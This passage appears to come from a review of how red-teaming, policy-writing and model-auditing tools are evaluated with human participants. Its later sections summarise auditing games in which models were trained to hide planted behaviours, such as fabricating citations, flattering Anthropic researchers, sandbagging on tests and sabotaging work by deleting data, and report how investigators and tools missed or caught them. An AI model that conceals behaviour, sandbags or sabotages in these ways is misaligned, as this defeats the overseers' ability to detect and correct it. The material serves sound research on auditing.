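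The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words. Generated experts did better than the baseline on both measures, with about seven more successes in every 100 attempts. Attacks using the hand-written ordinary users succeeded less often than attacks with no persona, so the benefit depends heavily on the persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks succeed and that details of everyday life make them more varied. That is plausible, but they tried only two hand-written personas of each type.

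GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. It did so in every condition, including the baseline, so this would distort the comparison only if it judged persona prompts more strictly or more leniently than others. The benchmark therefore gives a fair estimate of uplift for an automated program on those six models. That estimate may not apply to people using the interactive tool, because they choose their own personas, edit the results and get tired.

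The 11 practitioners who tried the interactive tool had about 10 minutes to rewrite prompts by hand, 10 to use the menus of risk categories and attack styles, and 30 to use the personas. All of them said they were surprised by the prompts their own personas produced and wouldn't have thought of those directions. Several used the tool's suggestions to get unstuck but didn't follow them closely.

Deng and colleagues write that working with the automated methods "led to more effective red-teaming overall". Their design can't support that claim, because the persona session was three times as long as either of the others and came last. They call for a follow-up experiment that doesn't fix the order of the sessions.

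Deng and colleagues also report that participants who made more edits to the persona prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). They conclude that refining prompts is probably a better use of time than writing personas. However, someone who makes more edits also makes more attempts, so has more chances to succeed. With 11 people, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94. The count of successes is also a little unclear, because the participant who wrote the most personas has a score of zero, yet the paper describes that person getting past the model's safeguards with an edited prompt. Deng and colleagues treat these figures as hypotheses for later studies, which seems right.

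### What an hour with a tool can establish

First-use studies are good at finding missing features. The version of Policy Projector that participants used could join concepts only with AND. The participant who wrote the policy on threats wanted it to apply to a threat combined with any of three kinds of violence, but had to require all three at once, so the policy would have missed many real threats. Lam and colleagues then added OR and NOT. One participant was enough to show that the rule language was too limited, and a larger sample would have added little.

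First-use studies also reveal misunderstandings. Three of the 12 participants were initially unsure how a concept differs from a policy, especially when their policy had only one concept. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how often users will be confused, but the designers can see which part of the screen to change.

Asking experts to think aloud shows how they reason, which may be the most lasting contribution of these studies. Before testing AdaTest++ on company employees, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers audit a model that labels text as positive or negative. One researcher found that the model gave a positive label to a sentence about not being invited to a friend's wedding. The researcher guessed that the sentence's cheerful first half was misleading the model, which suggested many similar tests. Rastogi and colleagues turned such strategies into fill-in-the-blank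 templates for less experienced auditors. Later participants found 37% of the model's failures they identified by using the templates directly.

In interviews, practitioners also describe the rest of their job. Lam and colleagues learned that policy designers struggle to keep their policies consistent with one another and spend a lot of time looking for examples to bring to meetings. One participant in Deng and colleagues' study thought most persona prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. A team could use that remark to decide where the tool needs a human editor.

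Finally, these studies show whether an expert can produce anything with the tool. In Lam and colleagues' study, all 12 policy designers wrote a policy for an unfamiliar model in about half an hour. Any difficulty they had understanding the map or fitting their ideas into the if-then format didn't prevent them from writing one.

These studies don't show uplift, because uplift is the difference between working with the tool and working without it, and they have no sound measurement of work without it. The five minutes with a web page and the ten minutes of rewriting by hand are poor baselines because they differ from the sessions with the tool in several ways at once. Lam and colleagues say that their design does not allow reliable quantitative conclusions about outcomes. A larger sample wouldn't help much, because the same design with 200 participants would only give a more precise estimate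 of the same mixture of influences.

### Participants who favour the researcher's tool

People in a study often work out what the researcher hopes to find from cues, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and adjust their behaviour to match. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured the strength of this effect by interviewing 450 men in Bangalore, India, some of them students at an elite scientific institute and the others auto rickshaw drivers.

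In the main experiment, 200 of the men watched the same short music video on two identical phones. The interviewer mentioned that one phone used "my new player". The interviewer's phone was about 2.5 times as popular as the other: 103 men preferred it, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The ratio rose to five when a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator. Among students, whose social status was close to the interviewers', the ratio was 2.3 with the foreign interviewer and 1.7 with the local one, though the lower figure could be due to chance.

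Dell and colleagues then made one video visibly worse. One student in 50 preferred the worse video when the interviewer had no connection with either phone, but ten in 50 did when the foreign interviewer said that the worse one was hers.

The students are the closest match for the practitioners in studies of alignment tools, and 38 of the 50 still chose the better video, so politeness didn't override what most of them could see. But it is much harder to see whether a policy has good coverage than whether a video is blurred, so politeness can sway a practitioner's judgement more easily. Practitioners may also have closer ties to the researchers than strangers in Bangalore did. Lam and colleagues' participants all worked at Apple, as did most of the research team, and Deng and colleagues found their participants through their own networks.

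The men's explanations are a reason to be cautious about interviews. One student, who had just watched two identical videos, praised the frame rate and resolution of the interviewer's player and offered encouragement for the next version. Dell and colleagues think such participants sincerely believed what they said. If so, a thoughtful, detailed quotation is not good evidence that a tool is better, even when the speaker is sincere.

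Other evidence suggests that the effect is not universal. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites survey experiments by Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in which telling more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis did not change the results. But those participants didn't have to tell an inventor in person what they thought of a tool. Measuring performance instead of opinion helps only partly, because a red-teamer who wants the new tool to do well may try harder with it. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) warns that researchers often don't control for these effects, particularly when they use objective measures such as performance.

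The remedies take little effort. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design and to ask for facts instead of opinions. For example, an interviewer could ask a policy designer to name one gap they would raise at their next meeting and explain what they would propose. Hiding where each result came from also helps. In *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), which compares automatic descriptions of computer code, the raters saw the descriptions in random order and didn't know which method had produced them. Policy designers from another team could likewise rate policies in random order, without knowing which were written with a tool.

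### The appeal of anything new

A tool may also benefit simply from being new. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) reports an experiment designed to isolate this effect. The researchers gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and in a label that said "old" or "new". The researchers varied which version carried which label and which one people tried first.

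Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new", depending on the product. The label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Performance changed less, though people missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. Participants showed the bias regardless of their general attitude to technology. Ma and colleagues tested everyday products, so the size of the effect for a specialist tool is unknown. It could well be larger for policy designers who have never had a dedicated tool. Lam and colleagues mention excitement about any new tool as a possible bias in their study.

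Most of a first-use study takes place while the tool's novelty is most appealing. Ma and colleagues note that earlier research on activity trackers, virtual reality and other technologies often found a burst of engagement that faded with use. A simple way to check for this is to invite participants back a week or two later, once the tool is no longer new to them, and repeat part of the session. If the study includes a comparison tool, researchers can give both tools neutral names and choose a comparison that is also new to participants, so that novelty favors neither.

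### Practice and fixed order

Deng and colleagues had all participants complete the stages in the same order, so people could bring ideas as well as practice from earlier stages into the persona session. For example, they could draw on the risk categories from the second stage, which one participant found useful enough to wish for in the first.

Policy Projector has the same problem on a smaller scale. The four people who found no gaps with the web page found some with the map, but they were on their second attempt at the same question. A few more minutes with the web page might have been enough. However, some participants had already found their most obvious gaps, which would make the second attempt harder, and fatigue also hurts performance with whichever tool comes last. Because these effects run in opposite directions, researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a little from the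 result.

A practice run removes one of these influences. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which tests a system that helps people write prompts, had participants try the interface on an unrelated throwaway task before the measured session. The researchers could then measure how people wrote prompts, separately from how quickly they found the buttons. A practice run doesn't stop people from getting better at the task itself, so researchers should also give each condition the same amount of time and have half the participants start with the tool.

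Some studies need a fixed order because each stage teaches something that the next one uses. Deng and colleagues fixed the order for this reason. Researchers running such a study can add ten minutes of work by hand at the end. If participants do much better by hand than they did at the start, they have learned something during the session, and less of their improvement is due to the tool itself. This check is imperfect because some of what they learned may have come from the tool.

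### Baselines recalled from memory

After using the tool, Lam and colleagues' 12 participants rated how challenging it was to find policy gaps with it, then how challenging it was in their normal work. All 12 rated it easier with the tool. However, they rated their normal work from memory, just after using the new tool and while its makers were listening.

The two ratings also describe different tasks. At work, policy designers have to find examples, persuade colleagues, keep the policy consistent with others and defend it to leadership, while in the study they had to write down an idea they found interesting. The study task would be easier than their usual work even with only a pencil and paper. The ratings do show that practitioners find their present work hard, which is useful when deciding what to build.

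Researchers could improve on this in the same hour. Before showing the tool, they could ask about the designer's normal work on one particular policy. They could ask when the designer started it, how many examples the designer collected and which gap prompted it. Documents or bug reports can often confirm the answers. Better still, participants could do a short task with their usual documents and slides, which would give the researchers something to measure.

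### Developers who test their own tool

In most first-use studies, the people who built the tool also choose the task, run the sessions and interpret what participants say. Even if they are honest, they may notice praise more readily than complaints. In the Policy Projector study, the first author did the initial analysis of the sessions, and team members labelled the cases used to test the classifier. When a second author labelled the same 300 cases, the two labellers agreed with each other slightly more than either agreed with the software. This is reassuring about the labels, but two people who designed a tool together may also share an idea of what a concept means.

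Developers also keep improving the software. Lam and colleagues' paper describes the finished tool with all three operators, but explains that participants used an earlier version with only one. A reader who missed that explanation would attribute the participants' ratings to a tool none of them had tried. Giving the version number next to each result would prevent this mistake.

A small team can make its study somewhat more independent without paying for an outside evaluation. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, none of the participants had helped to build the system, and the person running each session had no authority over them. The researchers also rated how vulnerable each measure was to participants' wish to please. These precautions made the results more credible but did little to make them more general, because there were only four participants, all from the researchers' own institution.

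Publishing the raw results also helps. Lam and colleagues list their survey questions and every policy that participants wrote, so a policy designer at another company can read all 24 and decide how many are worth having. Deng and colleagues recommend that people who red-team with personas report failed personas as well as successful ones. They did this in their own benchmark, so readers can see that two of their four hand-written personas did worse than using no persona.

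## Controlled comparisons of people with and without a tool

A controlled comparison fairly measures what people achieve without the tool, which first-use studies do not. Researchers give people the same kind of task and the same amount of time with and without the tool, then compare the results. Few teams have done this for alignment tools. Park and colleagues did it for red-teaming, and PolicyPad did it for policy writing. Both studies report large gains, but it is hard to say exactly what improved in either.

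### Arranging a fair comparison

In a between-subjects comparison, researchers randomly assign some people to work with the tool and others to work without it. In a within-subjects comparison, each person works both with and without it. People vary a lot in how good they are at red-teaming, and a within-subjects comparison largely removes this variation by comparing each person with themselves. Researchers can therefore detect the same effect with fewer people, which helps when experts are scarce. However, the first session can affect the second.

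Counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with the tool and half without it, solves part of this problem. Suppose the tool adds *u* to a person's score and practice adds *p* to whichever session comes second. The difference between the two sessions is then:

- for people who start without the tool: *u* + *p*
- for people who start with the tool: *u* − *p*

The average is *u*, so practice cancels out. But people may also learn something from the tool that they can use without it. A red-teamer who has just seen a dozen suggested attacks, for example, could easily reuse some of the ideas. If this adds *c* to their later unassisted session, the difference for people who start with the tool is *u* − *p* − *c*, and the average falls to *u* − *c*/2, so the experiment underestimates the tool's effect. A between-subjects comparison avoids this but needs more people.

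An example from software security shows how badly a small between-subjects comparison can mislead. Programs called static analysers scan code for possible vulnerabilities, and developers decide which warnings are real, much as an auditor decides whether a suspicious reply is a failure. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary study in which 20 students and professionals judged warnings with two tools, a prototype that used a language model to explain each warning and a standard product called Qodana. The table gives the share of warnings they judged correctly.

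| | With the AI explanations | With Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who used the AI explanations first | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Ten people who used Qodana first | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The AI explanations scored higher than Qodana in the first session (0.52 to 0.24), but Qodana scored higher in the second (0.56 to 0.30), so either session alone would have favored a different tool. Within each group, the two tools did about equally well. Johnson and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to the order of the tools. However, the ten people who used the AI explanations first may have been better at the task, which would also explain why they did well with both tools. Ten people per group are too few to tell which explanation is right.

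### More attacks succeeded with AI assistance

Park and colleagues tested their red-teaming system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), in a counterbalanced experiment with 71 students. The students' average attack success rate was 4.0% without assistance and 14.2% with it, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. Across all students' messages, 11 of 248 succeeded without assistance (4.4%) and 51 of 310 with it (16.5%).

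The benefit was uneven across the 71 participants. Thirty had a higher success rate with HAAC, six had a lower one, and 35 had no success in either condition. In the individual results, which Park and colleagues publish in full, 32 people had at least one success with HAAC and nine had at least one without it, so the median success rate was zero in both conditions. People sent only about four messages in each 12-minute session, so a single success could raise someone's rate from zero to about 25%.

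HAAC also changed how people searched, though it barely changed the range of failure types they covered. People asked about an average of 3.1 kinds of product with assistance and 2.5 without. The typical attack strategy was used by 21.5 people with assistance and 10 without.

Messages that HAAC suggested succeeded 19.1% of the time, and messages that people wrote themselves in the assisted session succeeded 12.9% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the unassisted session, only 4.4% of people's messages succeeded. Park and colleagues think participants may have learned from the suggestions, and several students said they had. Participants may also have judged the replies differently in the assisted session because they could see the software's verdicts.

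### What counted as a success

Park and colleagues relied on each participant's own verdict. After a conversation, the participant wrote a reflection and submitted a report. The researchers instructed a language model, GPT-5.2, to extract the participant's conclusion from these texts and not to judge the reply itself. This is a reasonable way to sort hundreds of texts, but in the assisted condition, HAAC's Report Generator had usually drafted the report, partly from the findings of the Detector, the component that flags possible failures. Participants submitted 150 of 160 such drafts unchanged.

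The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted turns (a turn is one message and the reply to it). Participants also recorded a failure category, and for 264 of the 275 flagged turns they recorded the same one as the Detector. Yet the experiment counted only 51 successful attacks. If both figures cover the same turns and use the same idea of failure, the Detector was right about at most 51 of its 275 flags:

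51 ÷ 275 = 18.5%

At least 224 flags would then be false alarms. A program that flagged every turn regardless of its content would have been right 16.5% of the time (51 of 310), so the Detector's flags were almost no help in identifying which attacks had worked. A reviewer would have to read more than five flagged turns for each real failure.

Park and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures. Participants may have used the category to record what they were testing for, so a match wouldn't mean they agreed there was a failure. They may have kept the Detector's category even when they concluded that the assistant had behaved well. Or they may have believed most of the flags, and GPT-5.2 may have missed many of their verdicts, in which case the recorded success rate is far too low. Independent experts could find out which explanation is right by reading the conversations.

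If the 51 verdicts are what participants believed, they clearly didn't accept all of the Detector's flags, which would have put the success rate close to 89%, but even a modest influence could account for the entire gain. At the unassisted rate of 4.4%, 310 messages would have produced about 14 successes, 37 fewer than the 51 recorded. If the Detector's flags led participants to count a success on about one in seven flagged turns, the success rate would have risen by this much even if the attacks were no better.

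Some of that persuasion may have been useful. One student said the Detector repeatedly caught safety failures the student would have missed, while another felt that it "wanted to over report". It would be a real improvement if the Detector led students to read the replies more closely, but not if it only lowered their standard for calling something a failure. The blind judging that Park and colleagues recommend would show how much of the gain remains.

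### What practitioners needed before acting on a finding

In a second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems at or with the same e-commerce platform. Each tried an attack or two, read some of the students' audit records, and wrote down what they wanted to learn from the full set. They then looked for the answers on a dashboard that grouped the records by attack strategy, failure type and product.

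The four disagreed about where to start. One put severity before frequency. Another started with privacy, fairness and policy breaches because her team would escalate those even if they were rare. A third started with the most common failure and asked whether it came from the model or from a missing moderation layer. The fourth wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the label "safety" covered.

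A practitioner who started with the failures rated most severe would have relied heavily on the Detector's ratings. The students' severity ratings matched the Detector's on 81% of flagged turns, and the students rated 43% of assisted turns as high or critical, compared with 14% of unassisted turns. Sorting the combined records by severity would put mostly assisted findings at the top, whether or not those failures were worse.

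The practitioners also wanted to check the auditing software, and asked when its attack strategies had last been updated and whether they reflected current jailbreaks. One worried that generated prompts can "converge upon averages", so a long list of attacks would cover less than it seemed to. Another said her profession's job is "to manage the red teaming agents."

Two of the four interviewees wanted to rerun an attack after a fix, which requires the whole sequence of messages and the reason for the original verdict. Park and colleagues add that the record should include what the software wrote, what the person changed, and which versions of the model and the tool were in use. HAAC could be valuable for keeping such records even if it didn't raise the success rate. But the interviews show only what four people said they would need, and none of them had to decide whether to fix a real product.

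### PolicyPad and the workshops at OpenAI

In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of work, in which outside experts help write a model policy. They first observed and helped run 19 online workshops that OpenAI organised between January and April 2024. Nine clinical mental-health experts discussed how a model should answer people who ask about their mental health. The experts sorted example questions into categories, then drafted, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

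The experts had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't see what the rules would do. One of them said that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They also lost time on wording. Their discussions were richer when they had a concrete conversation to discuss. For example, after reading a message that hinted at dark thoughts, they proposed that the model ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had.

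PolicyPad lets a group write a policy in a shared document while each member privately tests the draft on a model that follows it. The group can also open an example conversation in the document and rewrite the model's reply. A second model then suggests a rule that would lead to replies more like the rewritten one. The software also checks the draft against criteria that Feng and colleagues call heuristics, such as whether the policy draws on real professional practice.

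For the experiment, Feng and colleagues recruited 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, and put them in eight groups of two to four. Each group had 25 minutes to write one section of a policy with PolicyPad and 25 minutes to write another with a simpler system. The simpler system had the same editor and a model to test the draft on, but no built-in examples, heuristics or suggested rules. One section covered the model's tone and the other its guardrails, the firm limits on what it may do. The researchers counterbalanced the order and the pairing of sections with systems.

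| | PolicyPad | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statements written | 77 | 55 |
| Novel statements | 40 (51.9%) | 10 (18.2%) |
| Rating by other experts: covers important considerations | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Rating by other experts: agreement with the policy | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |

The totals of 77 and 55 are calculated from the published counts and percentages. With PolicyPad, groups wrote 30 more novel statements but eight fewer that repeated something in existing policies.

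### Whether novel rules are better rules

Feng and colleagues called a statement novel if it added something to three existing sources: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and a set of principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. GPT-4.1 compared every statement with these sources under three definitions of novelty. Two of the researchers then made the final decision on the statements that met all three definitions.

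The two annotators initially agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They resolved most differences by discussion and counted a statement as not novel if they couldn't agree. This makes the count conservative, but it still depends on what two people on the project consider new. The paper also doesn't mention hiding which system each statement came from, and even fair-minded annotators might favor statements they knew came from PolicyPad.

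A rule may be novel because it is an excellent idea that nobody had written down, because it is a bad idea, or because it is too specialised for a general document. The Model Spec and Claude's constitution cover every use of a model, so they leave out many details of therapy and legal practice. One legal group wrote that the model should answer questions about what a person can do, but refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. The rule is clear and specific, but it could leave someone who can't afford a lawyer without much help. Some other lawyers in the study saw no problem with a model recommending actions.

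The experts' ratings are the closest thing in the study to a measure of quality. Each group rated the policies of another group in the same field, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the two systems. The study could easily have missed a real difference in quality, because the sample was small and most experts rated every policy highly, which left little room for one system to do better. Still, the ratings give no evidence that the more novel policies were better.

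To test the policies directly, researchers could apply both sets to conversations that nobody used while drafting, then ask other experts to judge the replies without knowing which policy had shaped them. Until somebody does this, the result is most useful to a team that wants new ideas and has staff to discard the bad ones. That team would benefit from having 40 candidates instead of ten. A team that planned to adopt the rules as written would need evidence about their quality.

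### Who supplied the new ideas

The experts accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested. Only PolicyPad offered suggestions, so some of the extra novelty may have come from the AI. Feng and colleagues don't say how many of the 40 novel statements began as suggestions.

A rule that PolicyPad suggests may still contain an expert's idea, because the tool bases each suggestion on how the group rewrote a reply. One lawyer said the suggestions helped when it was difficult to put thoughts into words, so there the AI seems to have supplied mainly the wording. But another participant liked suggestions that weren't quite right because they "gave us ideas" for other statements, and one mental-health group drafted slowly until the suggestions arrived. In these two cases, the AI seems to have contributed more.

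The heuristics may have contributed too. The one about professional practice led three groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a standard therapy technique, and two of them wrote guidelines for it. Feng and colleagues count such detailed procedures among the main sources of novelty. If that one-sentence heuristic prompted these procedures, a facilitator could read it aloud at the start of any workshop.

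Researchers could separate these influences by recording where each statement came from and counting the novel statements from each source. They could also ask a model, working without experts, to write rules from the same example conversations. If the model produced as many novel rules, a company might still want experts, but mainly to choose among the rules.

### Over-reliance on the tool's output

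Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output even when it is wrong. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove over-reliance, because accepting good suggestions is sensible. PolicyPad's perfect acceptance rate could reflect careful experts accepting good suggestions. It could also reflect politeness towards the group, since Feng and colleagues noticed that participants rarely challenged one another.

The evidence from HAAC is more worrying. If the 51 recorded successes are correct, participants chose the Detector's failure category on at least 213 turns where they didn't conclude that the attack had worked. They also left nearly all the drafted reports unedited. Those reports had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for the ones people wrote themselves, and a manager could easily mistake the extra length for extra care. One student, comparing the two conditions, said of working with the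 AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Park and colleagues distinguish help that prompts people's thinking from help that replaces it. A red-teamer given a suggested attack must still decide whether to send it and how to interpret the reply. Given a finished verdict or report, they can only approve or correct it, and approving is quicker. The distinction isn't absolute, since six participants said the suggested attacks had drawn their own ideas towards the same patterns. It still supports hiding the Detector's opinion until the red-teamer has recorded a verdict. The Detector could still catch overlooked failures, and the team would know which ones people had found alone.

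An experiment can also directly measure over-reliance on the tool. Researchers could plant a few flags on harmless replies and a few "no failure" verdicts on harmful ones, then count how often people accept each. Separate counts matter because accepting a false flag wastes time, while accepting a false "no failure" verdict may let a dangerous failure through.

### Counting groups instead of statements

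PolicyPad's novelty result rests on 132 statements from only eight groups. The statements aren't independent, because people in a group share a discussion. A conversation about confidentiality can easily lead to three related rules, all novel for the same reason. A difference as large as the one between 51.9% and 18.2% would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments if the statements were independent, but that probability doesn't apply here.

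Feng and colleagues don't report a significance test for novelty, and a sound one would treat each group as a single unit. The simplest would count how many groups wrote a larger share of novel statements with PolicyPad. If the systems were really equal and there were no ties, each group would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of all eight favouring the same system would be:

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128, or about 0.8%

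If seven groups favoured one system and one favoured the other, the corresponding figure would be about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. A single exception could therefore change the conclusion, although a test that also used the size of each difference might still detect an effect. On average, groups wrote five novel statements with PolicyPad and 1.25 without it. That gap is large enough to make a consistent advantage plausible, but the paper gives only combined counts, and readers would need the pair of counts for each of the eight groups to check.

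Park and colleagues correctly calculated one success rate per person in each condition for their main comparison. When they compared the messages people wrote themselves, 12.9% succeeded with assistance and 4.4% without. But that test treats several messages from one student as separate evidence, so the difference is less certain than their figures imply.

### Features tested as a bundle

In both experiments, one condition had all the new features and the other had none. HAAC's users got suggested attacks, flags and drafted reports together, so the gain in success can't be credited to any one of them. The result is still useful to a company deciding whether to buy the whole package. A company that could switch parts off would need to know the effect of each feature, because the suggested attacks might help people while the flags mislead them.

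A factorial experiment tests a tool's parts separately. For HAAC, it could have four conditions: no help, suggested attacks only, flags only, and both. If the success rate rose as much with flags alone as with both, that would strongly suggest that people were judging replies differently. The experiment would need more sessions or more participants, but each participant would provide information about both features.

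Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a later experiment, where 24 people compared a redesigned version of their software with its predecessor. Several parts had changed at once, including the length of the explanations and the AI's access to the rest of the code. With the new version, the odds that a participant proposed a correct fix were 2.6 times higher. The researchers conclude that the redesign performs differently, but they don't claim to know which change was responsible. They detected no difference in how accurately people judged whether a warning was real, and they describe that result as uninformative rather than as evidence that the versions were equal.

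### What the baseline left out

Before HAAC's experiment, every participant heard about the types of failure and saw one or two example attacks. Only the assisted condition gave them suggestions based on a set of 12 attack strategies, with a worked example for each relevant strategy. A sheet listing the strategies and examples might have provided much of the same benefit. The experiment had no condition with such a sheet, so it can't show how much the interactive software added.

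*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that instructions alone can affect red-teaming results. The researchers adapted five sets of real red-teaming instructions into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, keeping its attack method the same. Across 22,500 attacks, success rates tended to be higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined harm explicitly. People might respond differently than models, but it would be easy to give people with and without the tool the same written examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues also recommend that researchers publish the instructions they use.

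The simpler system that PolicyPad was compared with let experts test their draft on a model, which the experts in the OpenAI workshops could not do. PolicyPad's advantage over a spreadsheet and a video call might therefore be larger than its advantage in the experiment.

In other respects the comparison favoured PolicyPad. Groups spent 15 minutes learning and trying it but only five on the simpler system, so they had more time to start thinking before the measured PolicyPad session. PolicyPad also displayed complete example conversations, whereas groups using the simpler system could only ask for a document with the opening messages. Showing the full conversations in both conditions would have separated the value of the examples from that of the software.

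Five of the ten mental-health experts had taken part in the earlier workshops, where experts tried successive prototypes of PolicyPad and suggested improvements. They were partly evaluating their own design, which adds to the usual pressure to favour the researchers' tool. Excluding them would have left a very small study, but the researchers could have reported the newcomers' results separately.

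### Preference and performance

Researchers who study how people work with AI have long known that liking a system is different from doing better with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns about two ways of evaluating systems that explain an AI's decisions. A subjective measure is a person's own report, such as a rating of trust or preference. A proxy task is a simplified stand-in for the real one, such as predicting what the AI will decide instead of making a good decision with its help.

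In Johnson and colleagues' recent preliminary study, 13 of the 20 participants preferred the AI explanations. People rated them 4.24 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.45 for Qodana, but were about equally accurate with the two tools. Asking only for opinions would have misleadingly suggested a clear success. In the later experiment, the usability score rose from 77.3 to 85.0 out of 100, and people also proposed better fixes. Preference and performance can improve together but don't always, so a rating alone, whether good or poor, doesn't establish how well people work with a tool.

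Results from these experiments may not carry over to professionals. HAAC's participants were mostly beginners, and an experienced red-teamer might find it slower to read the suggestions than to write an attack. Experienced therapists and lawyers tested PolicyPad, but writing rules for AI models wasn't their job.

There is little evidence from professional red-teamers. Deng and colleagues studied 11, but the fixed order of their sessions rules out a fair comparison. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) describes a study of a tool called Amplio with 18 experienced red-teamers at Apple. Each used three methods, in random order, to add prompts to a safety dataset. The random order keeps practice effects from biasing the comparison between methods. But all three methods are part of Amplio, so the study can show which one works best, but not whether any of them is better than the red-teamers' usual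 methods. A fourth session with those usual methods, included in the same random order, would have provided that baseline.

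## Tests on models with planted problems

Park and colleagues had to rely on participants' judgments of what counted as a failure, because nobody knew which failures their shopping assistant had. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by training a known flaw into a model, asking investigators to find it, and checking their reports against it. Researchers often call a model with a planted problem a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In an auditing game, one group plants the problem and another looks for it without being told what it is.

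Researchers who plant the problems know how many there are, so they can calculate the share that investigators find, which nobody can do for an ordinary model. But the score covers only planted problems, so an investigator may get no credit for finding a genuine flaw that the model had all along.

### From the planted flaw to the marked report

In AuditBench, one such test, Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours. For example, one model invents citations about AI safety, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The first learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second learned from 40,000 invented documents in which researchers report seeing the behaviour in a fictional AI called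 PRISM-4. This second version then plays the part of PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them to hide it, again in two ways. The milder training used only good answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The tougher training, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used confessions as examples to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models. The researchers then ran each model through 50 scenarios to check that it still showed its behaviour.

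The investigator, an AI agent, knows that the model has a hidden behaviour but not which one. It questions the model until it has written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words), then submits ten guesses. A language model compares the guesses with the right answer and records a success if any match.

This marking is generous, because in a real audit somebody would have to follow up the nine wrong guesses. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses the AuditBench investigator to look for hidden preferences, counts a report as correct only if it names the preference, such as owls or Fanta, and gives no credit for reporting that the model "seems biased". However, its investigators know they are looking for a preference, which narrows the search considerably. Success rates from two auditing games are therefore hard to compare unless the hints and the marking were the same.

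A method can also pass such a test without being better than the methods auditors already have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. This is evidence that the method works in controlled settings, but the paper leaves the comparison with other auditing methods to later work, so it's still unknown whether the method improves on them.

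### Human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated raters that grade a model's answers during training, even where the scoring was mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

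The game shows that skilled people with good access can find a hidden objective. It can't show which tool they needed, because the successful teams could study the model's activations, search its training data and talk to it. The teams also had different members. Even the benefit of fuller access is uncertain, because if access made no difference and one of the four teams happened to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. To isolate the effect of a single tool, researchers would need to assign it at random among many teams of similar skill.

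Marks and colleagues' game had no healthy models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which might lead a developer to release a dangerous model as a harmless one. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that performed normally but had distracting quirks. Another team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours investigating which ones sandbagged.

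The investigators classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three healthy models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, no better than if they had called every model a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models can't provide reliable detection rates. The team that made the models was also trying to fool the investigators, so the result is better evidence about catching a malicious developer than about finding flaws that arise by accident.

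People did much better against models that didn't try to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two healthy models. Petri, the automated testing tool, produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

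Petri's scores and summary reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the summary reports left it out for the other two saboteurs, and those two models' average scores looked like those of the healthy models. All five models were somewhat erratic, so a few serious incidents were hard to spot among many minor ones. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues therefore show that a person added a lot to Petri's results, but they don't show how much Petri helped, because nobody audited the five models without it.

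### AI agents as investigators

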